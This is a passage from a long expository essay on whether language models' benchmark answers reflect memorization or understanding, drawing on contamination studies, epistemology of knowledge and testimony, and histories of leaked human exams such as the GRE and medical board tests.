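A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If b is 900 and c is 600, χ² is 60, although the net loss is only 300 questions out of about 14,000, or 2 percent. A significant result therefore rules out chance, but the new wording may still have been slightly harder, since distracting phrases make a question harder for people too.

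The source of the rewording can also affect the result. In a smaller test by Reddy M and Karmakar, GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5 to 56.4 percent, but GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points, possibly because its own phrasing was easier for it to understand.

A model that still answers correctly when a question is reworded has more than a stored string of text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves "memorization" for near-exact retrieval that tolerates only small changes in form, and uses "comprehension" for answers that stay correct under larger changes. Comprehension in this sense doesn't require working out the answer, because the student who was told the answer to Question 17 will get any rewording of it right, and so will a model that has stored the fact.

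### Changing the numbers or the conditions

Testing whether a model works out its answer requires changing the question so that the correct answer changes too. If Question 17 asked about the primes between 100 and 160, a remembered answer of 10 would be wrong.

It is difficult to keep a changed question as hard as the original. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, changed GSM8K problems by adding digits, replacing whole numbers with decimals, or writing the numbers in base 2, so that 300 became 100101100. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell from 82.0 to 25.6 percent. Most people would also do worse on problems written in base 2, so the drop doesn't show what share of the answers the model had memorized. GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, avoids much of this difficulty.

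Another way is to make the altered question *easier*. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

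Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 percent on the original riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. A hundred adults did better on the altered ones, with 80.5 percent against 50.5 percent on the originals. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, it was nearly always because they looked for a trick.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle. The model with the best recall completed 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings). This correlation alone is weak evidence, because stronger models may both remember more and reason better. But when a model recalled a particular riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and *less* likely to solve the altered version,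 whereas general ability should help with both. The best explanation is that the altered riddle triggered the memory of the original, and the model gave the original answer, which no longer fitted.

The comparison with people is less telling. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so they were comparing models that had seen the riddles with people who hadn't. Someone who has heard the riddle about the horse might well give its name on hearing the altered version too. The question "How is this possible?" also suggests that there is something to explain. And the models answered without the extended reasoning that many of them can use, so they had little chance to catch the mistake.

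### Rewards that taught nothing

Wu and colleagues generated new problems, rather than altering old ones, to explain a puzzling result from reinforcement learning. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues got the same result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a 50 percent chance of a reward, whether or not it was right. Llama gained little or got worse.

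They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, and trained Qwen on 700 of these at a time. Qwen improved steadily on new expressions when the rewards were correct. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from training the model to handle the chat layout. Before training, it did much worse when questions came in that layout, and much of the apparent improvement only brought it back to the accuracy it already had without the layout.

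Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to a rule in the training method that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20 percent of its old value. A token at 0.50 has to stay between 0.40 and 0.60, and random rewards tend to leave it there. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the rule doesn't stop it from rising. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about. They argue that this included memorized solutions on MATH-500.

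They say these results rule out the possibility that Qwen is simply good at mathematics, but that seems too strong. A model can be confident of a step because it has memorized the solution or because it knows algebra, and the rule would strengthen both. The random expressions are also a different kind of task. They have answers such as 8586.00036544592, and even a skilled model is rarely confident of those. New problems in the style of MATH would have been a fairer comparison. The best evidence that memory played a part is still that Qwen could finish more than half of the questions from their openings.

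### Comparing confidence with and without similar examples

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, by Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), introduces CoDeC, a contamination test that doesn't examine answers. Showing a model an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps it predict the next one, because the model picks up the style and format. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example helps little and may disrupt its recall.

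For each item x in a dataset, the researchers measure the average log-probability that the model assigns to the item's tokens, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The difference is

Δ(x) = log P(x after another item) − log P(x alone),

and the CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If a second item makes 85 of 100 questions less probable, the score is 85 percent.

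On models with published training data, a randomly chosen dataset that the model had trained on had a higher score than a randomly chosen one it hadn't 99.9 percent of the time. Zawalski and colleagues suggest treating scores above 80 percent as a warning sign. Most of the more than 40 recent models they tested scored well below that on common benchmarks.

Most unseen datasets score below 20 percent, but some reach 60, either because the model trained on something similar or because their items are so varied that one doesn't help with the next. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. The main validation used large portions of the models' training text, such as scientific papers, and a benchmark that appears in only a few scattered copies may be harder to detect.

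More importantly, the score describes a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether the model recalled any particular answer. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. A high score may therefore come from familiarity with how a benchmark's questions look, as in soft contamination.

### Recall and derivation in the same answer

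Many answers involve both recall and working out, although these tests are based on the idea that a model does one or the other. Qwen, for example, may have recalled the end of a question and then solved the problem. A model can also recall a method and apply it to new numbers, or work through most of a solution and fill in one step from memory.

Li and colleagues tried to distinguish recall from reasoning token by token, using OLMo 2 because its training text is public and searchable. At each step, they compared the model's ranking of its 20 most likely next tokens with how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training text. A close match suggests that the model is following a common phrase. They made similar comparisons with words in the question and in the earlier part of the answer.

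In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appears in a list. It wrote "appearing 5 times", although the correct count is 6. The words "appearing 5" are common in the training text, and the ranking matched the frequencies closely (a correlation of 0.81). In the tasks studied, the immediately preceding words were the strongest of the three influences for up to 67 percent of wrong tokens.

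That figure doesn't mean that memory caused 67 percent of the errors. The method only identifies the strongest of three sources of memorization, so it never attributes an error to bad reasoning. A match with common phrases is also only a correlation, since a correctly derived token may be a common one. And remembering ordinary phrases is very different from remembering a benchmark question.

Interfering with an answer halfway through would give better evidence. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) tests whether models rely on a remembered final answer or a remembered chain of reasoning by changing which of the two the model can see and in what form. Question 17 allows a simple version, in which a tester deletes 127 from the model's list of primes between 100 and 150 and has the model continue. If it writes 9, it counted the list. If it writes 10, either it noticed the gap or the answer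 never depended on the list. Repeating this on many questions, with changes that are hard to notice, would give a rough estimate of the share of answers that depend on the written steps.

One would also need to know how much exposure to the answers raised the score. Singh's design, in which one copy of a model trains on an answer and another doesn't, would work for questions that the models can solve. If the unexposed copy gets 60 percent right and the exposed copy 90 percent, exposure accounts for 30 points of the exposed copy's score. The exposed copy may have recalled the answers behind the other 60 points too, even though it could have worked them out.

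Neither test cleanly separates recall from working out the answer on a question like that, because the model can answer it either from memory or by counting. If one method is blocked, the model still gets the answer by the other.

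## Can a model know an answer it cannot derive or explain?

Suppose these tests had shown conclusively that one model answers Question 17 correctly in any wording, always from memory, and can't count the primes in any other range. That model would be in much the same position as the student who has only his teacher's word for the number. Both lack what philosophers call *understanding*, which the solver has. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge.

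### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose the teacher also tells the student that the solver had to strike out only the multiples of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The student then knows that these five numbers are enough, but the solver also understands why. If a number below 150 is the product of two smaller numbers, they can't both be 13 or more, because 13 × 13 is 169. So one of them is at most 12, and every number from 2 to 12 is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11.

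The student could also memorize the reason and say "because 13 × 13 is 169" when asked. But if he can't see what 169 has to do with it, he doesn't understand. In a well-known example from Duncan Pritchard, a child asks why his house burned down and hears that faulty wiring caused it. The child now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

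Alison Hills has tried to spell out what is missing in such cases. On her account, someone who understands why a thing is so can, in the right circumstances,

- follow another person's explanation of it,
- explain it in their own words,
- draw the conclusion when given the reason,
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reason is slightly different,
- give the reason when given the conclusion, and
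- give the right reason in a similar case.

The solver can deal with similar cases. To find the primes between 150 and 200, she also strikes out the multiples of 13, because 169 is now in the range, and stops there because 17 × 17 is 289. The student doesn't know how to adapt his sentence about 169. Tests that change the numbers in a question measure this ability, so a model that fails them may lack understanding but still know the original answer.

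*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Philosophers of science generally agreed, but nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about the subject disagreed. On a view like Grimm's, the solver simply knows more than the student, including how the facts depend on one another. Grimm accepts that grasping such a connection differs psychologically from the way people often come to know a fact.

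Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding can survive luck that would destroy knowledge. In his example, someone reads a book about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America and can then answer any question on the subject correctly. If the book were right only by luck, Kvanvig thinks, the reader would understand the subject without knowing the facts. Grimm disagrees and holds that luck can undermine understanding as it undermines knowledge in Gettier cases. Pritchard thinks only some kinds of luck prevent understanding. If a child hears that wiring caused a house fire from a guest in a fire officer's costume who is guessing, the child gains neither knowledge nor understanding. In another case, a real fire officer tells someone who knows about wiring, but everyone else nearby is in costume and would have made something up. Pritchard thinks that person understands why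 the house burned down but doesn't know why.

This dispute affects methods more than single answers. Suppose a model learned to count primes from a forum post whose author made up a procedure that happened to be correct. If the model can use, explain and adapt the procedure, Kvanvig would say that it understands, wherever the procedure came from. This reasoning does not extend to a model that learned only the answer "10" from the same author, because a bare answer contains no procedure to use or adapt.

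In *Understanding*, Sullivan argues that the abilities on lists like Hills's are the same kind of cognitive ability that ordinary knowledge of facts involves, and she doubts that they are a special practical skill like knowing how to ride a bicycle. That seems right about the student who was told the answer, since he can work out from what he knows that there are more than eight primes in the range. A model that can only complete one stored line can't do this, so it may lack ordinary knowledge as well as understanding.

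The student still knows that there are ten primes. Whether a belief is reliable, sensitive or safe depends on how the person came by it and how it is connected to the facts, not on whether they could have reached it alone. Hila's demand for reflective justification comes closest to requiring understanding, but the student can meet it by assessing his teacher instead. So if a model's memorized answer isn't knowledge, the reason must be something other than the model's inability to derive or explain it, such as a careless source or the lack of any belief.

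### The doctor who didn't read the scans

Knowing a fact may not be enough to entitle someone to state it. In *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011), Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist with fifteen years' experience, whose patient Derek has severe abdominal pain. His scans arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Relying on this alone, Matilda gives Derek the diagnosis as a plain fact.

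Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis, because Nancy is reliable, but shouldn't flatly assert it. Matilda's knowledge is *second-hand*, since it comes entirely from Nancy's word, and *isolated*, since she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey argues that a specialist should be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part.

Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think that some assertions call for understanding, and that Matilda therefore lacks the right kind of support. Philosophers had mostly asked *how much* support a speaker needs before asserting something. If Carter and Gordon are right, more testimony wouldn't help her. If three other specialists read the scans and told her "cancer", she would be surer of the diagnosis but still unable to explain it.

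Other philosophers reject Lackey's verdict. Some think Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis, while others think she knows it and may say so. In *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, Benton changes the story so that Nancy, now a fellow specialist, sits in on the appointment. Matilda's evidence is the same, but telling Derek no longer seems wrong, because Nancy can answer his questions. Benton infers that the fault in the original case can't lie in how Matilda is related to the diagnosis.

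Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, argue that medicine and science couldn't work under Lackey's rule. In one of their cases, a laboratory analyzes routine blood tests and sends a blood specialist only the results, because she would reach the same conclusion from the data every time. It would be strange if she weren't entitled to tell a patient that he was anemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, gave the public many figures that others had worked out.

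They also point out an awkward consequence of the rule. Matilda is no expert on the reliability of hospital staff, so the rule allows her to tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer. Because what Nancy knows must be true, this obviously implies that Derek has cancer, which the rule forbids Matilda to say.

On their account, speakers who fall short have usually failed to meet an expectation that comes from their particular relationship with the listener. A congressional committee that summons a NASA manager to explain the Challenger disaster expects him to have studied it, and may feel cheated if he merely repeats what a colleague told him that morning. But an engineer who mentions the cause of the disaster in passing, while testifying about nuclear plants, does nothing wrong by repeating her colleagues' finding.

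What users can reasonably expect from a model also depends on the request. For someone who asks how many primes lie between 100 and 150 for a quiz, a remembered answer is enough. Someone who asks a model to check a calculation for a bridge expects it to check *that* calculation. If the model recognizes a similar textbook problem and repeats the textbook's answer, the user can reasonably complain even if the answer happens to be right.

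Matilda can also tell Derek that Nancy read the scans, and Derek can then ask Nancy. A model that has stored "10" usually can't identify the answer key it came from, so the user has no source to consult.

Bird and Hills add that the committee knows from the manager's credentials that he is reliable when he uses his own expertise, but that those credentials are little evidence that he picks reliable informants. When he passes on a colleague's finding, the committee may come to know the cause of the disaster without being able to know that it knows. Similarly, a model's good record on new arithmetic problems gives a user no assurance about answers it has copied from a key.

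Some people deny that models assert anything. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues this on the grounds that asserting a sentence involves a complex mental context as well as uttering the words. If that is right, rules of assertion don't apply to the model, but they do apply to a doctor or journalist who repeats its answer as their own. They also apply to the blood specialist when she reports an automated system's analysis. She can properly pass on the result because the laboratory refers every difficult sample to her. Most chatbot users can't count on a similar safeguard.

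### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Asking for an explanation is a less reliable test of understanding for models than for students. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

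Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures *potemkins*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Their explanation starts from how exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept, f, labels each possible example as fitting the concept or not, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, which form a set F_h. An exam can therefore use a *keystone*, a small set of questions S chosen so that

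if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and all their examples wrong in the same way. But this guarantee covers only human interpretations (F_h). If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

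To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table gives their error rates on the other tasks when they had defined the concept correctly.

| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers |
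|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | About 28% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification figure as 0.55, because they double it so that 1 stands for guessing.

Memorization would explain a gap like this. Definitions of the haiku and of Pareto optimality, an idea from economics, appear in many texts, so a model can repeat one much as the key-learner gives "10". The examples were mostly new to the models, and included some poems from competitions held after their training data ended. But the study wasn't designed to test whether the models had memorized the definitions, and a model that had only partly learned a concept could also be better at describing it than applying it.

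One objection is that reciting a definition is a poor test of understanding even for people. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium in game theory but can't find one in a simple game. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and tried stricter tests that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

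They also consider whether the tasks were too hard, and reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. The examples are persuasive, but giving people the same tests would have provided better evidence. Some tasks also need skills beyond the concept. A person with a poor ear may understand what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and still write bad rhymes, and models process text as tokens, which carry little direct information about sound. The psychology examples were posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias a post shows.

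Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the models' concepts are also inconsistent. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model whether it was an example. On their scale, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, the models averaged 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

In a second procedure, a model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. The researchers also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which means that about 31 percent of the grades were not as expected. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may wrongly approve its own mistakes.

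That second figure is hard to interpret. A model that approved every answer would misjudge all the deliberately wrong ones and score 1, the same as guessing, even if all its genuine answers were right. The two tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least consistent models on the first (0.61) but had the lowest potemkin rate on the second (0.36), while Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the more consistent on the first (0.09) and had the highest rate on the second (0.86). The tests used different material, but their rankings should agree more if both measured a general failure to understand. The error rates for classifying, generating and editing are easier to trust, although they come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and current models may have much lower rates.

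### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can also recommend the right thing but be wrong about why it works. Chacón Sartori (2026) studied this in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model looked at measurements, proposed a cause for the current performance, chose a change and saw the result.

One task was to speed up small programs by choosing among 12 hints for the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. The measurements showed only indirectly what the processor was doing. The other task was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes, with direct measurements of how the training was going.

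| Task | The change improved the result | The explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model predicted that processing several numbers at once would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2 percent. For the network, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made training unstable, but after the remedy it chose, the loss rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

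Chacón Sartori suggests that the model did well with compilers because its training text contains decades of sound advice about them. The model could follow that advice successfully while being wrong about how it worked. It would then resemble a student who was told the answer and makes up a reason when asked for one.

The figures are uncertain. An explanation counted as right if the measurement it named moved in the predicted direction, so a correct explanation could fail because its effect was too small to register, and a wrong one could pass by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. The gains could also be tiny: the best speedup in the example above was 1.27 percent, and random changes might produce gains of that size quite often. Another experiment varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. Average success rates were 33 percent with five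 rounds and 20 percent with ten, which is hard to reconcile with the headline 72 percent. The study also covered only two tasks, so it can't establish how common the pattern is, and Chacón Sartori claims only that it can occur.

Epistemologists say that to count as knowledge, a belief must be *based* on the reason that supports it. Someone who has good evidence for a claim but believes it because of a horoscope doesn't know it. Chacón Sartori concludes that the models' successful actions are not properly based on their explanations.

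For memorized answers, the effect of a bad explanation depends on whether the answer came from it. Suppose a model answers Question 17 by listing ten numbers, including 143, which isn't prime, and leaving out 139, which is. It concludes that there are ten. If it got the total by counting its list, the answer is true by luck, like Smith's belief about the coins. If it instead recalled 10 from a sound answer key and produced a list of that length to match, the list is worthless as an explanation, but the answer is as much knowledge as it would have been without the list. Healthy people also routinely invent reasons for their choices, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in work from 1977 that Chacón Sartori cites. Someone who remembers that Vienna is the capital of Austria still knows it, even if they add a false story about how it became the capital.

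### When recall is all there is to know

Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish concepts, which are rules that apply to many cases, from facts such as Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809. Nobody can show a deeper grasp of that date by applying it to a new case. A historian can say which records establish it, but someone who only remembers the date can still fully answer when Lincoln was born.

It is not a defect that a model cannot derive a date or the name of a capital city. A model that learned from a reliable answer key that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1919 is in much the same position as a student who read it in a history book. Questions in mathematics and programming, however, are usually meant to test whether the model can work out the answer.

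| Task | What the examiner usually wants to find out | What a memorized answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Give the year of the Treaty of Versailles | Whether the candidate remembers it | Nothing |
| Count the primes between 100 and 150 | Whether the candidate can count primes | The method |
| Repair a fault in a program | Whether the candidate can find and repair faults | Finding the fault |
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes | Whether the candidate can construct or follow a proof | Possibly nothing, if the candidate can follow it |

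A memorized proof differs from a memorized answer such as "10" because it contains the reasons for its conclusion. Very few people could have discovered Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but many learn it, can explain each step, and understand why the theorem is true. Nothing on Hills's list requires a person to have found the explanation, so a model that learned the proof from a leaked answer key could understand it as well as they do. The model would have to be able to explain why each step follows or spot an altered step, and reciting the text would not show that it could do either.

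The wording of a question doesn't always show whether it tests memory or understanding. "What is seven times eight?" tests memory when a teacher wants to know whether a class has learned its tables, and understanding when she wants to know whether a child sees what multiplication is. Many questions need both. To work out a safe dose for a patient with kidney disease, a doctor has to remember how the body clears the drug and then reason about this patient. A model that memorized the dose from a medical benchmark might know the right answer for the patient in the question but recommend a dangerous dose for the next one.

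Leaked answers still spoil a test that consists only of recall questions. A history benchmark might ask for a sample of 500 dates because it can't ask for all of them. A model that memorized the answer key could know all 500 as fully as any student knows a date, but know hardly any others.

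## What do leaked exams and memorized test banks show about human test-takers?

A student who saw the questions of a history exam in advance would pose the same problem as a model that had memorized the 500 dates. Examiners call a candidate's access to questions or answers before an exam *item preknowledge* (an "item" is a question).

Exam questions leak mainly because good ones are expensive to write. Wang (2016) explains in *Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using a Predictive Checking Method* that tests that run on demand reuse some of their questions to save the cost of writing new ones. Two examples are the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and TOEFL, a test of English. Each use gives candidates a chance to remember a question and pass it on. They don't always do so, and Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, warns against confusing a question's exposure in past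 exams with its compromise. The two differ much as contamination and memorization do.

### What a leak does to a score

Testing bodies don't usually ask whether a candidate with preknowledge *knows* the leaked answers. They ask whether the score still supports the conclusions that people draw from it, which is the question of its validity. The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides the route from an answer to a decision into four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains for examiners. For an exam on prime numbers that includes Question 17, they would be:

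- *Scoring*, from the answer "10" to a mark.
- *Generalization*, from the marks on these questions to how the candidate would do across everything the exam could have asked.
- *Extrapolation*, from there to how well the candidate handles primes outside exams.
- *Implications*, from that to a decision, such as a place on a mathematics course.

A validity argument gives evidence for each step. For generalization, *Validation of educational assessments* mentions the way examiners sampled the questions and the number they used. A leak leaves the scoring step alone, since "10" is still right and still earns the mark, but it breaks generalization. The questions may be a perfectly fair sample of the subject and yet no longer a fair sample of what this candidate can do. (A misprinted key breaks the scoring step instead.)

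### Withdrawing a score without blaming the candidate

On this view, a testing body can withdraw a score without accusing anyone of cheating. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, explains its rules for teacher licensing exams in *Why and How ETS Questions Test Scores* (2017). ETS handles misconduct and doubtful scores under separate procedures. It can question a score because the candidate may have had access to the questions or answers beforehand, but it cancels the score only if every member of the review panel finds "substantial evidence" that the score is invalid. The candidate can also choose to cancel the score and take another test for free.

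China Economic Review reported that ETS also voided the scores of about 24,000 people who took the GRE one October day, because it had mistakenly reused a test from 2005. Many of them had presumably never seen the old test, but ETS couldn't tell who had. It offered them a special test in November, a place at the next scheduled one, or a refund.

Separating a score's validity from blame is less comfortable when the evidence concerns particular people. In January 2024, the United States Medical Licensing Examination program (USMLE, 2024) announced that it had found anomalous results associated with Nepal. It invalidated the scores of a group of candidates and required them to take a new exam. One of them, Latika Giri, sued. According to MDedge, the examiners told her that her answers were improbably similar to those of other candidates, her performance was unusually high, and her response times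 were abnormal. She said she had studied hard and had not cheated.

The court refused to restore the scores for the time being. According to MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*, the invalidation affected 832 graduates, and the judge gave most weight to public safety. If Giri is telling the truth, she lost a score that accurately measured her ability. The examiners hold that nobody could rely on it until she had confirmed it on new questions. This was a serious setback for her because she was about to apply for hospital training.

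### Exams that leaked

In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent about 20 of its staff to take the computer version of the GRE over several weeks. They pooled what they remembered and rebuilt parts of the test (Deseret News, *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found*, 1994). ETS suspended the computer test for a few weeks, although it had no evidence that students had done the same. Its president told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that ETS didn't have "an infinite supply of questions."

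The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that test-takers in China, South Korea and Taiwan had posted questions from memory on websites. The computer test ran six days a week and reused its questions, so later candidates saw some of the same questions. ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. The South China Morning Post reported that average verbal scores rose by up to 100 points, on a scale that then ran from 200 to 800. Government Technology reported that only verbal scores rose sharply.

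A graduate adviser at the University of Texas told CBS News that every year someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English. This is one man's recollection, but it is what we would expect if the scores were no longer good evidence of ability outside the test.

It is uncertain how many candidates used the websites. In South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, a Tsinghua University graduate said that most people studied for themselves and the share of cheats was not especially big. However, if the websites caused the whole 100-point rise in the average score and each user gained 200 points, half of all candidates would have used them. But 100 points was the upper figure, and better teaching may have contributed to the rise.

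In an announcement reprinted by the Chinese education network CERNET as *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), ETS acknowledged that graduate deans had "no way of knowing" how a candidate from the affected places had earned a score. It went back to paper tests there and retired each version after one use.

Radiologists in the United States had been sharing exam questions for longer. In January 2012 CNN reported on "recalls", questions that trainees memorized during their certification exam and wrote down afterwards for others. The collections covered at least 15 years of questions and answers, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CNN investigation targets radiology board exam cheating*. They were so useful because half of each year's questions came from earlier exams, according to Health Imaging's *ABR cracks down on exam recalls*. A trainee who had memorized every reused question and could answer 60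 percent of the new ones would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80 percent.

In *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'*, Yee found that some radiologists called using recalled exam questions cheating, while others called it a common practice and part of a trainee's learning. Candidates had agreed not to share test material, so sharing it broke a rule, but we can't tell from that what they learned. Fifteen years of questions must cover a good deal of radiology, and someone who studied why each answer was right would learn more medicine than someone who memorized the letters.

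The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) treated its own leak as misconduct. In June 2010 it sanctioned 139 physicians for sharing or soliciting questions from its certification exams (ABIM, 2010). They had taken a review course whose operators asked them to send in questions from memory right after the exam. ABIM removed hundreds of questions from its pool and suspended some physicians' certification for up to five years.

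Its spokeswoman told HealthLeaders that the action mostly concerned what physicians had done with the questions after taking the exam. A physician who passed honestly and then sent in the questions could therefore lose certification even though the score was a sound measure of skill. The 24,000 GRE candidates, by contrast, had done nothing wrong but had no usable scores.

ABIM's president called the practice "brain dumping". In professional certification, a *braindump* is a website that offers real exam questions with answers. The test-security company Caveon lists buying and memorizing these answers as an example of preknowledge. A candidate who has done this can finish quickly, so some programs plot each candidate's total time against their score. *Detecting Suspect Examinees* (2017) includes such a plot for an international certification exam of 40 multiple-choice questions, and one group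 of candidates forms a separate cluster. At the median response time of 43 seconds, 40 questions would take nearly half an hour, but candidates who only have to recognize the questions could finish in a few minutes.

### Questions published to be learned

Studying from old questions isn't always cheating. In *ABIM exam controversy*, the blogger doctorrw (2010) pointed out that college students do it all the time and that some professors encourage it by posting old exams online. Every student then has the same access, and a careful professor writes new questions for the next exam.

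Some authorities publish the whole bank of questions they draw an exam from, as with driving theory tests in some countries. Student pilots have also long used published questions to prepare for written exams. Memorizing is partly the aim in these cases, because a learner who has memorized what each road sign means has learned what the examiners wanted.

Even when a question bank is published, a test score can still generalize to the whole bank. Suppose the bank has 1,000 questions and each candidate gets 30 at random. Someone who has learned 800 of the answers can expect to know about 24 of the 30, so the score is a fair estimate of how much of the bank they have learned. Someone who gets hold of the 30 questions beforehand can expect to score 30 whether they have learned 800 of the others or none, because they know which questions will appear.

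Extrapolating from written answers to practical skill is still a problem, because someone who can pick the right stopping distance from a list may not brake in time. This is one reason learner drivers also take a road test and student pilots a flight test.

### Gains that stayed with one test

Test scores can also overstate how well pupils know a subject even when no one has leaked the questions. In the late 1980s, many American school districts began to judge schools by their test scores. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied this practice in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district had used one commercial test, "Test C", until 1986 and then switched to another, "Test B". In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

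The table gives the median school's mathematics scores as grade equivalents, in which each tenth is about a month of schooling. The national average for third grade in spring was 3.7.

| Year | Test | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

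The district's official scores fell when the new test arrived but recovered by 1990. However, pupils scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986. Part of the original drop came from Test B's harder national averages. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median school was about six months ahead on the test that teachers were preparing pupils for.

The gap also appeared when the same pupils took both tests. In a group of roughly 750, the median pupil scored at the 67th national percentile on Test B and at the 51st on Test C. Another group took a test the researchers had built to cover the same mathematics as Test B with different kinds of questions, and scored 15 percentile points lower on it. The researchers had first tried this test in two other districts to allow for its harder format. Results in reading were mixed, and the median pupil had the same grade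 equivalent on both tests in 1990.

Pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave some of them a second version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two versions were within two percentile points of each other. This makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation and suggests that pupils hadn't just memorized the official questions. Lower effort and more practice, for example, could have canceled each other out, but it's more likely that pupils had learned how to do any version of Test B. The gains of models that train on semantic duplicates of benchmark questions seem similarly shallow.

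Some of the same researchers had earlier compared the gains that states and districts reported in the late 1980s with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a separate national survey. They concluded that the gains were partly spurious.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a later critique, argues that there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores, and that much of that evidence comes from this one study, which identifies neither the district nor the tests. This is a fair complaint because nobody can repeat the study, though the district probably wouldn't have taken part without anonymity. The critique mainly weakens the claim about cause, since results from one grade in one district can't establish that pressure on schools generally inflates scores. These pupils still did much better in mathematics on the test they had prepared for than on others.

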